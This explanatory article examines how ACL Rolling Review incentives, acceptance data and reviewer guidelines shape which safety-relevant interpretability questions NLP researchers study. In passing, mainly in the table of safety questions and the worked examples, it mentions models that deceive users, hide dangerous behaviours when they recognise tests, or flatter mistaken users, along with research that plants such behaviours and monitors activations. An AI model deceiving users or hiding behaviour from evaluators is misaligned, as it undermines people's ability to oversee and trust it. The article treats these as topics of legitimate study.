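# How incentives in NLP venues shape which safety-relevant interpretability questions get studied

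## Interpretability, safety questions and how an NLP paper gets published

Interpretability research explains a language model's behaviour by studying its internal computation or the causes of its outputs. Much of it appears at venues for natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies how computers can process human language. The main venues are the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL); its sister conferences EMNLP, NAACL and EACL; the journal TACL; and BlackboxNLP, an interpretability workshop.

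Critics of this literature hold that NLP venues reward papers on small models and tractable tasks, at the expense of the questions that matter most for AI safety. A small model here has fewer than about ten billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The criticism both describes the literature and claims a cause, and each part needs its own evidence. Some researchers in the field accept at least part of the description. In "BERTology in the Modern World", one of the INTERPLAY Workshop's *Accepted Papers*, Michael Li and Nishant Subramani observe that large models dominate NLP, but knowledge of how they encode linguistic information still rests on studies of early models such as BERT and GPT-2. The largest original versions of BERT and GPT-2 have roughly 0.3 and 1.5 billion parameters, respectively.

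### Looking inside a model

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from these activations. To build one, a researcher collects sentences with known labels, records the activations they produce and fits the classifier. If it then labels new sentences correctly, the information was present at that layer, though the model may not use it. In the talk *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in LMs*, the speaker applied probing to harmful and safe responses. In some layers the method separated the two accurately. In others it chose between them at random, or it accepted both or rejected both.

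A circuit is a set of model components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The standard example is indirect object identification: given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A student workshop paper in ACL's *Proceedings of the 64th Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2026) describes a model that does this perfectly after training on the task. The model has only one layer and two attention heads (the parts that move information between words), so the whole explanation fits in a paragraph. One head has an additive role and the other a contrastive one, and together they pick out the right name.

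Larger models are harder to analyze, partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that approximates an activation *x* as a weighted sum of many learned directions, *x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, where *b* is a constant and training keeps most of the weights *f* at zero. Ideally, each direction, or feature, corresponds to one concept. Shallow Review's *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* lists 44 papers on this approach. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained SAEs on the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model and found a feature that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

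Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. For example, to make a model decline questions that have no answer, a researcher can average its activations on unanswerable questions, subtract the average on answerable ones, and add a multiple of the difference *v* to the activations *x* in later runs, giving *x* + *αv*. The organisers of ACL 2026 named such abstention among the behaviours whose internal "knobs" they hoped authors would find.

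### What a safety question demands

A question is safety-relevant if its answer would help people detect, predict or prevent harmful behaviour by capable models. The funder Open Philanthropy (2025) sought proposals on several such questions, including whether models can hide dangerous behaviours, how to monitor activations, and how to estimate rare misbehaviour from a model's internals. The table also covers deception and lists what a study of each question would need.

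| Question | Capability of the model | Access | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the model deceiving its user? | Enough to know the truth and say something else for a purpose | Activations while it answers | Cases where the model lied, as opposed to being mistaken |
| Is it hiding a dangerous behaviour during tests? | Enough to carry out the behaviour and to recognise a test | Weights, and usually the means to retrain the model | Models in which researchers planted the behaviour |
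| Can a monitor that reads activations catch harmful use? | Close to that of the model in service | Activations during use, at low cost | Labelled conversations, including attempts at evasion |
| How often will the model do something harmful but very rare? | Modest for developing a method, high for applying it | Weights | The true rate of the behaviour |

The last column causes the most trouble. When a small model gives a false answer, it has often just made a mistake. A researcher who instructs a model to lie knows the answer is false, but is then studying obedience as well as deception. Rare behaviour takes many samples to observe. If a model does something once in ten million responses, a tester needs about thirty million samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

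Researchers therefore often use a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for a safety problem they cannot yet test directly. Monitoring is the easiest of the four to turn into a conference paper because it comes with labels and an accuracy score. A first version can also run on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Outsiders usually cannot read the activations of the most capable closed models.

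### One paper's route to publication

A doctoral student might build a probe for lying in a seven-billion-parameter open-weight model and want to present it at ACL 2026. The paper would go first to ACL Rolling Review (ARR), the reviewing system that the main NLP conferences share. The last deadline for that year's meeting was 5 January.

The student has to choose a track, the subject area used to direct a paper to suitable chairs and reviewers. ACL's call listed "Interpretability and Analysis of Models for NLP", "Safety and Alignment in LLMs" and a special theme on explainability, which the organisers described as distinct from the interpretability track. A paper on a probe for lying could plausibly fit any of the three. The general list of areas in ACL Rolling Review's call, as it stood in November 2026, has no entry for safety or alignment. An older guide, ACL Rolling Review's *Area Keywords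 at ARR* (2024), puts probing under interpretability and red teaming (attacking a model to expose its faults) under language modeling. The choice matters because the matching software favours reviewers who named the same track, so it may determine whether the student's reviewers know more about probes or about misbehaving models.

Papers must also fit the venue's scope. ACL Rolling Review warns authors that its venues are "NOT generic machine learning conferences" and expects a substantial contribution to the computational processing of human language. A study of verbal lying should meet that requirement, but a study of an AI agent that conceals its actions on a computer might have to justify its relevance.

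At least three reviewers then read the paper, and each gives three scores. For soundness, they judge the evidence, deciding whether the paper is "sufficiently sound and thorough", in the words of the form reproduced in *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026). For excitement, they rate their own interest, which ACL Rolling Review says they need not justify. For the overall assessment, they recommend an outcome, also considering novelty and impact. The organisers of ACL 2023 explained that separate scores for soundness and excitement help authors tell whether they need to revise (low soundness, high excitement) or were unlucky in the reviewers' tastes (high soundness, low excitement). For the student's paper, doubt about whether the labelled lies are really lies belongs under soundness, and a feeling that deception in a small model hardly matters belongs under excitement. Reviewers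 can also raise the latter in the written review, since the form quoted in *Judgment-Grounded Expansion for Peer Review Generation* (2026) lists "limited perceived impact" as a possible weakness.

The student may answer each review and report small additional experiments that a reviewer asked for. The rules probably don't allow repeating the whole study on a model ten times the size at this stage, so a reviewer who insists on it is in effect asking for a resubmission.

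An area chair next writes a meta-review, which weighs the reviews and the replies and ends in a score. On the scale in ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Area Chair Guidelines* (2024), the chair gives 5 to put a paper forward for an award, 4 to recommend the main conference, 3 to recommend Findings (the publication for sound papers that the conference did not select), 2 to advise resubmission in the next cycle, and 1 to advise against resubmission. Chairs can also give half points. The guidelines require soundness for both Findings and the main conference. To reach the main conference, a paper also needs excitement, novelty, impact or some other distinction, which the chair judges case by case. An argument that a question matters for safety would help a paper at this point.

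Reviews for the January cycle came out on 10 March, and authors had until 14 March to commit their papers to ACL, which meant sending the paper and its reviews to the conference for a decision. They could instead revise and resubmit to ARR in a later cycle. On 4 April, ACL announced whether each committed paper was accepted to the main conference, accepted to Findings or rejected. The conference does not have to follow ARR's scores. *Survivors, Complainers, and Borderliners* (2025), an analysis of online discussion about reviews, quotes an author whose paper ACL 2025 rejected despite scores of 4, 3 and 2 and a meta-review recommending Findings. People whose high-scoring papers are rejected are especially likely to post about it, so this case is little evidence of how often such rejections happen.

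Today's students also face a cap on how many submissions get reviewed. *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (ACL Rolling Review, 2026) reports 17,087 submissions for a pool of 10,636 reviewers, or nearly five reviews per reviewer at three reviews per paper. *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (ACL Rolling Review, 2026) introduced the cap in response. From October 2026, a submission is guaranteed review only if its authors provide a qualified person to serve as a reviewer or chair. The rest enter a lottery for the remaining capacity.

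Getting published matters a good deal to doctoral students because supervisors, hiring committees and fellowship panels look at publication lists. Awards matter too: according to the area chair guidelines, one "could mean a lot for junior authors' careers". Publications also help with getting later work reviewed. In 2025 ACL Rolling Review counted someone as a qualified reviewer only after two papers at main ACL events or in Findings and at least one more elsewhere in the field. It has since broadened the criteria, but a newcomer without a record still usually depends on a qualified colleague. A rejected paper is delayed by at least another cycle, and a project that begins by planting a hidden behaviour in a large model may take months before the student knows whether there is anything to report, so a probe on a familiar task is a much safer choice.

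### Four explanations for small-model work

That calculation would push a student towards small models even if no reviewer had ever objected to a safety paper, which is one reason to distinguish between several possible causes.

Critics most often blame reviewer norms. If reviewers undervalue safety-relevant questions, acceptance rates should differ by topic among papers of similar quality, and the written reviews should show why. A difference in rates alone would be weak evidence, because rates vary by topic anyway. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, examined 50,289 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and found acceptance rates from 18.3% to 46.0% depending on topic. Topic also helped to predict the decision among papers with the same average score. Their data cannot show whether this reflects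 bias, better papers in some areas or chairs who correct for harsh reviewers. Equal rates would not rule out an effect of reviewer norms either, because students who expect hostile reviews may never write the paper, and conference records contain only submitted papers.

Benchmark culture influences research earlier, when researchers choose a problem. A task such as indirect object identification has a known right answer and earlier results to compare against, and a newcomer can get started in a week. If this is what keeps researchers on the same questions, papers should cluster on such tasks even when researchers have the resources to study larger models, and a good new benchmark for a safety question should lead more of them to study that question fairly quickly.

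Limited compute and access could explain why researchers study small models, even if nobody prefers them. At two bytes per parameter, a model with seven billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes of memory and fits on one good graphics card. A model with seventy billion takes up 140 gigabytes, more than a standard 80-gigabyte data-centre card holds, even before the researcher stores any activations or trains an SAE on them. If this explanation is right, authors at companies should study larger models than authors at universities, and model sizes should rise when hardware gets cheaper or someone releases a stronger open-weight model. The same university group should also study equally small models when it publishes outside NLP.

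The remaining explanation is that studying small systems is good science. In a model with two attention heads, a researcher can check every component and tell a wrong explanation from a right one. If that is the reason, researchers free of conference pressure should also start small, and some do. Open Philanthropy's call includes a research area for toy models. MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* profiles a researcher at that non-profit who uses toy setups to study how estimates from a model's mechanisms can beat methods that treat it as a black box. But someone who picks a small model to learn about large ones should eventually test the result on a large one, and a literature without such tests would need another explanation.

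All four causes can operate together, and they reinforce one another. Researchers who could only afford small models become reviewers who consider small models normal, and they design the next benchmark for models of that size. The most informative cases are those where one cause changes and the others don't, such as when a well-funded laboratory submits to ACL, or when a researcher leaves a university for a safety organisation and keeps the same computing budget.

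## Conference records of submissions and acceptances

If reviewers at NLP conferences undervalue interpretability, those conferences should accept a smaller share of interpretability papers than of others. The most detailed public figures come from ACL 2023, the last annual meeting at which most authors submitted directly to the conference instead of through ACL Rolling Review (ARR). *Program Chairs' Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023* (Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues, 2023) gives acceptance rates for 26 tracks and 11 types of contribution. Interpretability had a somewhat higher acceptance rate than average both as a track and as a contribution type, though these figures need careful interpretation.

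### The interpretability track in 2023

The track "Interpretability and Analysis of Models for NLP" received 189 direct submissions. Chairs accepted 24.34% of them to the main conference and 28.04% to Findings, compared with 20.73% and 18.36% for the conference as a whole. Part of this difference arises because the rates are calculated with different denominators.

The rates for the whole conference are based on all 4,559 direct submissions, but the 26 tracks account for only 3,693. Most of the missing papers probably never got a decision, since the chairs count only 3,847 direct submissions that went through full review and got a final decision. A paper withdrawn early would then lower the conference's rate but not any track's. Dividing acceptances by 3,693 instead gives an average rate across the tracks of about 23.8% for the main conference and 21.6% for Findings.

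By this fairer comparison, the interpretability track placed about one more paper in the main conference than an average track of its size, and about twelve more in Findings. That is a modest lead for one conference, and among 26 tracks a few will land that far from the average by luck. Another 20 papers came to the track through ARR, and 18 were accepted, but authors had seen their reviews before deciding whether to commit a paper, so they mostly held back weak ones.

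The near-average rate for the main conference also partly reflects a target of about 22% used by the senior area chairs, who run the tracks. Even if reviewers had disliked a track's papers, the track would still have filled most of its places with the strongest of them, so a strong dislike of interpretability might hardly have changed this rate.

### Papers with an interpretability contribution

Authors also declared their papers' contribution types, choosing about 1.7 per paper on average. The figures by contribution type are better evidence than the track rates because the types spanned tracks and had no quotas.

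"Model analysis & interpretability" was the second most common type, after engineering experiments. It appeared on 25.29% of the 3,847 papers with a final decision. Chairs accepted 51.8% of those papers, compared with 45.27% of the rest and 46.92% overall. These rates are much higher than the track's because they include acceptances to both the main conference and Findings.

About a quarter of the 3,847 papers (973) carried the interpretability label, five times as many as the track received. With groups this large, a gap of 6.5 percentage points is about three and a half standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Other differences between the papers still could. For example, long papers got into the main conference more often than short ones (23.50% against 16.53%), and interpretability papers may have been longer on average. Rogers and colleagues fitted a statistical model to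 separate such influences, but they left out the interpretability label, and the model predicted decisions little better than one with no information about the papers.

The chairs then asked whether the dedicated track had caused the good result, perhaps because its reviewers were sympathetic. The table shows acceptance rates inside and outside the track, with paper counts calculated from the published percentages.

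| | Declared interpretability | Did not declare it |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability track | 52.69% of about 167 | 57.14% of about 21 |
| All other tracks | 51.61% of about 806 | 45.18% of about 2,853 |
| Whole conference | 51.80% of about 973 | 45.27% of about 2,874 |

The chairs write that interpretability papers had a 4.45% higher acceptance rate outside their own track, but their table doesn't show this. The 4.45 is the difference between the two cells in the top row, which both describe papers inside the track. The comparison they describe is in the first column, where the acceptance rate was about one point lower outside the track. The 4.45-point difference also rests on very few papers. The percentages fit 12 acceptances out of 21 and 88 out of 167, and with one fewer acceptance among the 21 the difference would vanish.

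To explain their supposed finding, the chairs suggest that reviewers appreciate papers that add analysis to another contribution. The second row supports that idea better than the figure they cite. In other tracks, papers that declared interpretability did 6.43 points better than papers that did not.

About 83% of the papers that declared interpretability were in those other tracks. Many were presumably about translation, dialogue or question answering and also examined why a system behaved as it did. The advantage therefore applies to interpretability and analysis in the broad sense, much of which has little to do with detecting or preventing harmful behaviour.

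ACL 2023 also took the unusual step of using software to match papers to reviewers by contribution type as well as subject. For about 85% of reviews, it found someone who had asked for that type of work. An interpretability paper in the translation track therefore had a good chance of reaching a reviewer who wanted to review interpretability work. Such papers might fare worse at a conference with looser matching.

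Two other paper types are relevant to the criticism of small-model work. Papers on efficient methods and low-compute settings did slightly better than the rest (50.27% against 46.56%), so limited computing was not an obvious handicap, at least for papers that presented it as a strength. Position papers, the natural format for arguing that researchers should ask different questions, also did better (53.54% against 46.74%), but there were only about 99 of them.

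### How a penalty on safety work could stay hidden

The 2023 data are hard to reconcile with a general prejudice against interpretability. But critics are mainly concerned with safety-relevant questions, which neither the track nor the contribution label identifies. ACL 2023 had no safety track, so a paper on whether models deceive their users could have been submitted under interpretability, large language models, ethics or that year's special theme, "Reality Check".

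A small group of papers can have a much lower acceptance rate than the rest with little effect on the overall rate. Suppose that 50 of the 973 interpretability papers addressed safety-relevant questions and that chairs accepted only 15 of them, or 30%. The other 923 would need an acceptance rate of 53% to produce the published 51.8%. Even a penalty this large on safety work would have lowered the published figure by only about one point.

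The records also omit papers that students were too discouraged to write, which can make the figures look better than they should. If such a student studies syntax instead of hidden behaviour and reviewers like the result, the paper counts as a success for interpretability, even though the student chose the topic out of caution. The data are also old. Authors submitted these papers in January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release, when few of them had access to a model capable enough for the questions that now concern safety researchers.

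The same records offer some reassurance to anyone with an unfashionable question. Reviewers' lack of enthusiasm kept many papers out of the main conference, but some were still published in Findings, where about half the papers had excited at most one of their three reviewers.

Researchers can now test directly how safety-relevant papers fare. ACL Rolling Review (ARR) releases reviews that authors and reviewers have donated for research, and ACL's *Resources* page lists a 2025 release as the first to include submissions that conferences had not accepted. Since May 2026, the agreements have also allowed ARR to collect paper drafts, along with reviews and scores from before and after the authors' reply. Data on papers that no venue accepts now stay confidential for two years. A researcher could label the interpretability papers in these releases by whether they address a safety-relevant question,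 then compare the two groups' soundness and excitement scores. However, authors have to consent, and those with embarrassing rejections may be the least willing.

### Totals without tracks, 2024 to 2026

Interpretability papers have become more numerous since 2023, but no later conference appears to have published a comparable breakdown. The programme chairs of EMNLP 2025 and ACL 2026 give totals and special-theme figures in the front matter of the proceedings, but no table of tracks. The totals below come from ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) and *2025Q3 Reports* (2025), and from the front matter of ACL's *The 2025 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing* (2025) and of the 2026 annual meeting (ACL, 2026).

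| Conference | Submissions | Main conference | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL 2024 | about 4,835 | 940 (19.4%) | 975 (20.2%) |
| ACL 2025 | about 8,360 | 1,699 (20.3%) | 1,392 (16.7%) |
| EMNLP 2025 | 8,174 | 1,811 (22.2%) | 1,417 (17.3%) |
| ACL 2026 | 12,148 | 2,296 (18.9%) | 2,163 (17.8%) |

Submissions to the annual meeting grew two and a half times in two years, while acceptance rates changed by only a few percentage points. The conferences accepted more papers as submissions grew, so growth alone has not made it much harder to publish on any subject.

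Since 2024 every paper at these conferences has come through ARR, which makes submissions harder to count because many authors never commit their reviewed papers to a conference. For 2024, NAACL counted 2,434 submissions: 2,328 papers from the December 2023 cycle whose authors had named NAACL as a desired venue or named none, 17 whose authors had first preferred another conference, and 89 from other cycles. Authors committed only 1,140 of these papers.

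EMNLP 2025 had a special theme on the links between NLP and other disciplines, and theme papers did no better than the rest. The chairs accepted 73 of the 100 theme papers committed to the conference, either to the main conference or to Findings, compared with about 72% of all 4,512 committed papers. The theme can look favoured because its acceptance rate is almost double the conference's overall rate of 39.5%, but the overall rate also counts poorly reviewed papers that dropped out before commitment.

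### What ACL 2026 asked for

The closest substitute for a recent figure on interpretability is ACL 2026's choice of "Explainability of NLP Models" as its special theme. In the call for papers on ACL's *Main Conference* page, the organisers asked authors to "focus on understanding the internal workings of the model" and offered a dedicated session and an award. They later added a panel on the theme and a keynote by Tania Lombrozo, a cognitive scientist who studies explanation.

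The theme was a deliberate incentive to look inside models. The organisers suggested studying how to measure whether an explanation is faithful to the model's actual reasoning, whether explanations can expose predictions that rely on sensitive attributes such as race or sex, and how explanations might help people find errors in training data. They justified the theme by the need for trust and accountability in healthcare, finance and law. Only one suggested topic, about internal "knobs", comes close to the methods that safety researchers would use to find or suppress deception.

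The call listed safety and alignment as a separate topic, one of more than thirty general topics, and gave no description of it. The organisers plainly welcomed safety papers, but the published figures don't show how those that used a model's internals fared.

The theme received 124 submissions, about 1% of the conference's total. The chairs accepted 29 to the main conference and 27 to Findings, a combined rate of 45%, compared with 36.7% for the conference as a whole. Both rates count papers at the review stage, so they can reasonably be compared. At the conference's average rate, the chairs would have accepted about 45 theme papers instead of 56. The surplus may reflect the theme's special status more than reviewers' tastes, since organisers who have promised a session on a subject have some reason to fill it.

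The front matter also describes how the ACL programme chairs made final decisions, which may matter more to unusual safety projects. They aimed for a balanced programme and gave priority to "work at a mature state of development". Seeking balance could help a rare topic, but maturity is harder to show for a question with no established test, such as whether a model is hiding a behaviour, than for one with a standard dataset and years of earlier results.

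### Too many papers for the reviewers

In 2026, submissions to ARR grew faster than the number of reviewers and area chairs. ARR received 10,518 submissions in January and had 8,633 reviewers (the ACL front matter gives 8,594). At three reviews per paper, each reviewer had about 3.7 reviews to write. By May, submissions had risen by 62% and reviewers by only 23%, which raised the load to about 4.8. The shortage of area chairs was worse, as their number rose only from 1,415 to 1,424 and the average chair went from about seven papers to twelve.

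A year earlier, ARR's May 2025 cycle had 13,048 reviewers for about 8,000 papers, or fewer than two reviews per reviewer, although the organisers may have counted reviewers differently then. ARR's editors told ACL in their annual report that a new rule had just required all qualified authors to review. Even with this many reviewers, more than half of the papers lacked at least one review at the deadline.

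In May 2026 ACL Rolling Review responded to the surge by lowering the qualifications for reviewers and assigning more reviews to authors with several submissions. Its editors acknowledged that quality might suffer. Hurried or inexperienced reviewers might be harder on a paper that has to explain why its question matters than on one that improves a familiar score. However, no study has compared reviews of the two kinds of paper before and after the surge.

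The NLP researcher Ehud Reiter agrees that ARR has to change, and he argues in *What is the purpose of ACL conferences* (2026) that the community should first decide what the conferences are for. That purpose affects whom a rationing scheme should protect. A conference that exists mainly to train and certify NLP researchers can reasonably put its own members first, whereas one meant to attract the best work on language models from any source has more to lose by turning outsiders away.

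### Who gains from the October 2026 policy

Under the new policy, the qualified reviewer or chair who secures a paper's review is called a "service contributor" and can support at most two submissions. ARR rejects without review any paper that loses the lottery for the remaining reviewing capacity. Nobody may submit more than 20 papers per cycle, or more than five as first or joint first author.

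A paper's chance of being reviewed through the lottery depends on how many reviews ARR asks its contributors to write. Someone who supports two submissions writes at most ten reviews, or five per submission. Each submission needs three, which leaves two for papers in the lottery. In May, 38% of submissions had no contributor who could review. If that share stayed the same and every contributor wrote the maximum, there would be just enough reviews for all the papers. At four reviews per supported submission, a little over half of the unsupported papers would get reviews, and at three none would.

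Established NLP groups should find the new rules easiest to meet, because they usually have several qualified members. Even they will need to plan, since a laboratory with ten submissions must find five contributors. The caps mainly restrict people who put their names on a great many papers. A doctoral student who has spent a year planting and then detecting a hidden behaviour in one model will be far below the caps, and might get more careful reviews if the policy discourages hasty submissions.

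Newcomers, including safety researchers who have published little in NLP, have the most to lose. ACL Rolling Review (ARR) considered giving them one free submission but decided against it, because most people with unsupported papers in May had submitted only one. Newcomers can ask an outsider from any track to serve for them. But the role is demanding, because the outsider must know the paper, vouch that it is ready for a top conference and take on up to five reviews. ARR also requires contributors to find a replacement if an emergency prevents them from finishing. If they do not, every submission they support or have co-authored faces rejection.

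ARR has tried to reduce these effects. It has expanded the list of venues that count towards a reviewer's qualifications, and experienced reviewers without the usual publications can apply for manual approval. It also plans to match newcomers with mentors. The number of qualifying venues may matter more than the lottery for safety researchers who publish at machine learning conferences.

No one has yet tested whether the policy affects which research questions people choose. Topic plays no part in the lottery, so it would change the mix of questions only if people without contributors study different things from people with them. The first deadline under the policy was 12 October, for papers aimed at NAACL and COLING, another computational linguistics conference. Review cycles last ten weeks, so that one was still running in early December.

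## Reviewer guidelines and studies of written reviews

Written reviews record what reviewers disliked about rejected papers, which acceptance rates don't show. If reviewers push interpretability researchers towards or away from large models, their reviews should contain requests to use or avoid them. Nobody appears to have counted such requests, so most of the evidence comes from reviewer guidelines and studies of NLP reviews in general.

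### Objections that ARR discourages

ACL Rolling Review (ARR) gives reviewers a numbered list of common objections that may not be real weaknesses. The organisers of EMNLP 2020 started the list with eight entries. In *ACL’23 Peer Review Policies*, Rogers, Boyd-Graber and Okazaki (2023) published a version with 14, which they said came from authors' complaints about recent conferences. By May 2026 the ARR list had 17. The table applies five of these objections to interpretability, with invented examples.

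| Objection | Invented example | ARR's answer |
|---|---|---|
| H1: not surprising | "Of course later layers contain this information." | A result can seem obvious in retrospect even if nobody had tested it. |
| H5: not state of the art | "Fine-tuning changes the behaviour more than steering does." | Papers can contribute in other ways, including interpretability. The objection matters only if the authors claim the best performance. |
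| H9: too niche | "Few people care how models behave when they recognise a test." | A paper can make a big contribution to a narrow subfield. |
| H13: extra experiments | "Repeat this on three more models." | A paper needs enough evidence for its own claim. A reviewer who thinks the claim needs more must explain why. |
| H14: comparison with a closed model | "Does the best commercial chatbot do this too?" | The request is reasonable only if the answer bears directly on the claim. |

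A rule against an objection shows that the objection worried the organisers, but it doesn't show that reviewers often raise it. The list of rules grew out of complaints, and a few infuriating reviews can prompt many complaints.

Some other entries should help unusual safety projects. Under H4, reviewers should not penalize a paper for lacking precedent, and ACL Rolling Review acknowledges that more novel papers tend to be harder to publish. H6 protects negative results, such as the finding that a monitor misses most deceptive answers. Since October 2024, authors have also been able to report common faults in a review to the area chair, who judges whether the complaint has merit.

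### Two rules about model size

The guidelines are mixed on model size. H14 protects work on open models. Outsiders usually cannot trace a circuit in a closed model, so they usually cannot meet a reviewer's request for one. ARR suspects that reviewers who make such requests often assume only the "best" models are worth studying, and it replies that many important questions require more openness than those models offer.

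H13, not H14, applies when a reviewer wants the experiment repeated on a large open-weight model, such as one with 70 billion parameters. The reviewer can satisfy H13 by giving a good reason for the request.

ARR supplies possible reasons in a second list, of common problems in papers. Under R2, reviewers should object to claims about a wider population than the authors tested, and one of ARR's examples is "LLMs of a certain size != LLMs". Under M4, authors should explain why they chose their models and connect the choice to their claims. ARR accepts that every paper covers a limited number of models, and if the authors' selection suits the claim, reviewers have no grounds to complain that they would have picked different ones.

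ARR introduced H14 and the second list in the same October 2024 revision. The two are compatible because a small model can provide good evidence about small models, so whether a reviewer can fairly ask for a larger one depends on the wording of the paper's claim.

### An imagined circuit paper

Suppose two students want to know why a model agrees with users who are wrong. They take an open-weight model with one billion parameters and find six attention heads that seem responsible. When they switch those heads off, the model corrects the user far more often. They call the paper "Why Language Models Agree with Mistaken Users".

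A reviewer could fairly object to the title, because the students tested only one small model (R2). They can fix this without new experiments by naming the model in the title and abstract. The reviewer could also ask why they chose that model (M4). One sentence might be enough to answer this, for example by saying that it is the smallest model in its family that reliably shows the behaviour and that they could test every head in it. A third fair objection is that switching off any six heads might have had the same effect. Checking this would take a few more runs on the same model.

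Once the students have narrowed the claim, a reviewer's demand for a 70-billion-parameter model becomes a suggestion for future work. The same is true of a complaint that a simple instruction in the prompt reduces agreement more than switching off heads, unless the students present their method as the best remedy. The request to test a closed model is less clear-cut, because the reviewer can ask for evidence if the introduction states that commercial chatbots behave in the same way. The students can't look for the heads in a closed model, but they can send it a few hundred prompts or delete the statement.

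Researchers could also add a second small model from another developer, which would take far less compute than a very large one. If they found a similar circuit there, the circuit would be less likely to be an accident of one training run, but this still wouldn't show that a frontier model has one. The meaning of "similar" is also open to dispute. Trott (2025) argues in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that the field lacks clear principles for deciding when a mechanistic finding carries over from one model to another. Two competent reviewers could therefore disagree about whether the second model was necessary.

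None of these changes brings the paper much closer to studying the models that most concern safety researchers. The easiest, narrowing the claim, is enough to answer the objection about size. ARR also allows authors to mention an ambitious goal as motivation if they make clear that they have not reached it, so the students can open with deception by frontier models and then study polite agreement in a small one.

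Reviewers can still push for more important questions. H15, on papers that "should have done" something else, makes an exception for questions that are not worth asking. A reviewer can also give the narrower paper a low excitement score without stating a reason, which might keep it out of the main conference. Most of the pressure towards larger models or more important questions comes from reviewers' own judgement rather than the written rules, and its effect depends on what they find exciting.

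### Complaints at ACL 2023

The ACL 2023 chairs let authors flag faulty reviews by type of problem. Rogers and colleagues report that authors flagged 12.9% of 12,606 reviews. The most frequent complaint, made about 678 reviews (5.38%), was that the reviewer raised objections like those on the list, such as "not novel" or "too simple". Authors said the reviewer lacked expertise in 4.3% of reviews and misjudged the type of contribution in 1.21%.

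Each paper received about three reviews, so complaints about these objections affected at most about one paper in six. The chairs counted all such objections together, so the share that concerned extra experiments is unknown, and the share that concerned larger models must be even smaller.

The figures could be too low or too high. Authors withdrew 100 reviewed papers before the final decisions, and the chairs calculate that the share of problematic reviews could be as high as 15.3% if all the reviews of those papers were bad. But 95% of complaints were about reviews with at least one score of 3 or lower out of 5, and comments from area chairs suggest that many complaints were not fully justified. Authors seem to have reported unwelcome reviews as well as careless ones.

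The flagged reviews came from 1,311 people, 1,060 of whom received only one flag, so a handful of bad reviewers cannot account for the complaints. If these objections steer research, they do so through occasional lapses by a large part of the community, which are harder to fix than repeated lapses by a few people.

### How far reviewers agree

A shared norm against certain papers should make reviewers agree about them. The ACL 2023 chairs measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement among reviewers of the same paper with the disagreement that would arise by chance:

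α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if the same scores were distributed among the papers at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. The chairs used a version that counts scores of 1 and 5 as a bigger disagreement than scores of 3 and 4.

Alpha was 0.318 for soundness and 0.311 for excitement, so reviewers of the same paper disagreed about two-thirds as much as chance would predict. Substantial agreement starts at about 0.6, by a common rule of thumb. Two earlier conferences that used a single overall score had similar values, 0.318 at EMNLP 2022 and 0.348 at EACL 2023.

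Rogers and colleagues nevertheless see signs that soundness is the more objective of the two scores. When they reduced each score to a yes or a no, reviewers of accepted papers agreed unanimously on soundness 77% of the time and on excitement 37% of the time. This comparison is misleading because chairs seldom accept a paper that most reviewers consider unsound. About nine in ten soundness votes on accepted papers are therefore yes, and three such votes will usually agree even by chance. Alpha corrects for this, and for the same papers it was 0.03 for soundness and 0.09 for excitement. Across all papers, alpha for the yes-or-no scores was almost equal, at 0.22 for soundness and 0.23 for excitement.

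An author's soundness score therefore depended on the choice of reviewers about as much as the excitement score did. If a reviewer marks the two students down for using a small model, that may just be bad luck. But overall agreement could be low even if reviewers shared a prejudice against one rare type of paper, and the chairs did not calculate alpha separately for interpretability papers.

### Unjustified requests in ARR reviews

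The dataset of review excerpts in *LAZYREVIEW* (Purkayastha, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the closest anyone has come to counting requests for more experiments. The paper calls criticism "lazy thinking" when it relies on superficial rules of thumb without much supporting evidence. GPT-4 picked out passages that might qualify from the weaknesses sections of 684 ARR reviews of 476 papers from 2022. This produced 1,776 excerpts of one to five sentences each.

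Two doctoral students with reviewing experience labelled 500 of the excerpts, and a more senior researcher settled their disagreements. The labels were 16 types of lazy thinking, "none" and "not enough information". The students agreed poorly at first, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.31 (a measure of agreement between two annotators that corrects for chance). Clearer definitions and worked examples raised it to 0.52. The same changes raised a new group's kappa from 0.32 to 0.48, so part of the original difficulty came from ARR's wording.

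The most common type was "Extra Experiments", followed by "Not Enough Novelty" and "Language Errors". Purkayastha and colleagues link the first to NLP's shift towards machine learning, where researchers expect extensive testing. This finding is the best available evidence that reviewers ask for additional experiments without explaining why, and that they do so more than occasionally.

The category still reveals little about model size, because it includes requests for another dataset, language or baseline as well as for another model. The annotators worked from the reviews, not the papers, so they could see when a reviewer had given no reason but often could not tell whether a good one existed. GPT-4 was used to select suspicious passages, so the proportions describe those passages and not reviews as a whole. The sampled reviews may also be more favourable than usual, since ARR-DC, the project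 that now collects ARR's review data, warns that earlier collections were skewed towards papers with positive scores.

A language model labelled the other 1,276 excerpts. The researchers trained several open-weight models of 6 to 13 billion parameters on their data and chose the one that was best at naming the exact type of laziness. It was right 59.4% of the time in a test, so the 500 human labels are much more reliable for any count. Another of the trained models reached 91.2% on the easier task of deciding whether a passage was lazy.

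Labels of this kind can improve reviews. In an experiment, two pairs of doctoral students rewrote 50 reviews. One pair had only ARR's guidelines, while the other also had labels on the lazy passages. Judges found the second pair's rewrites more constructive than the first pair's in 70% of comparisons and less constructive in 25%.

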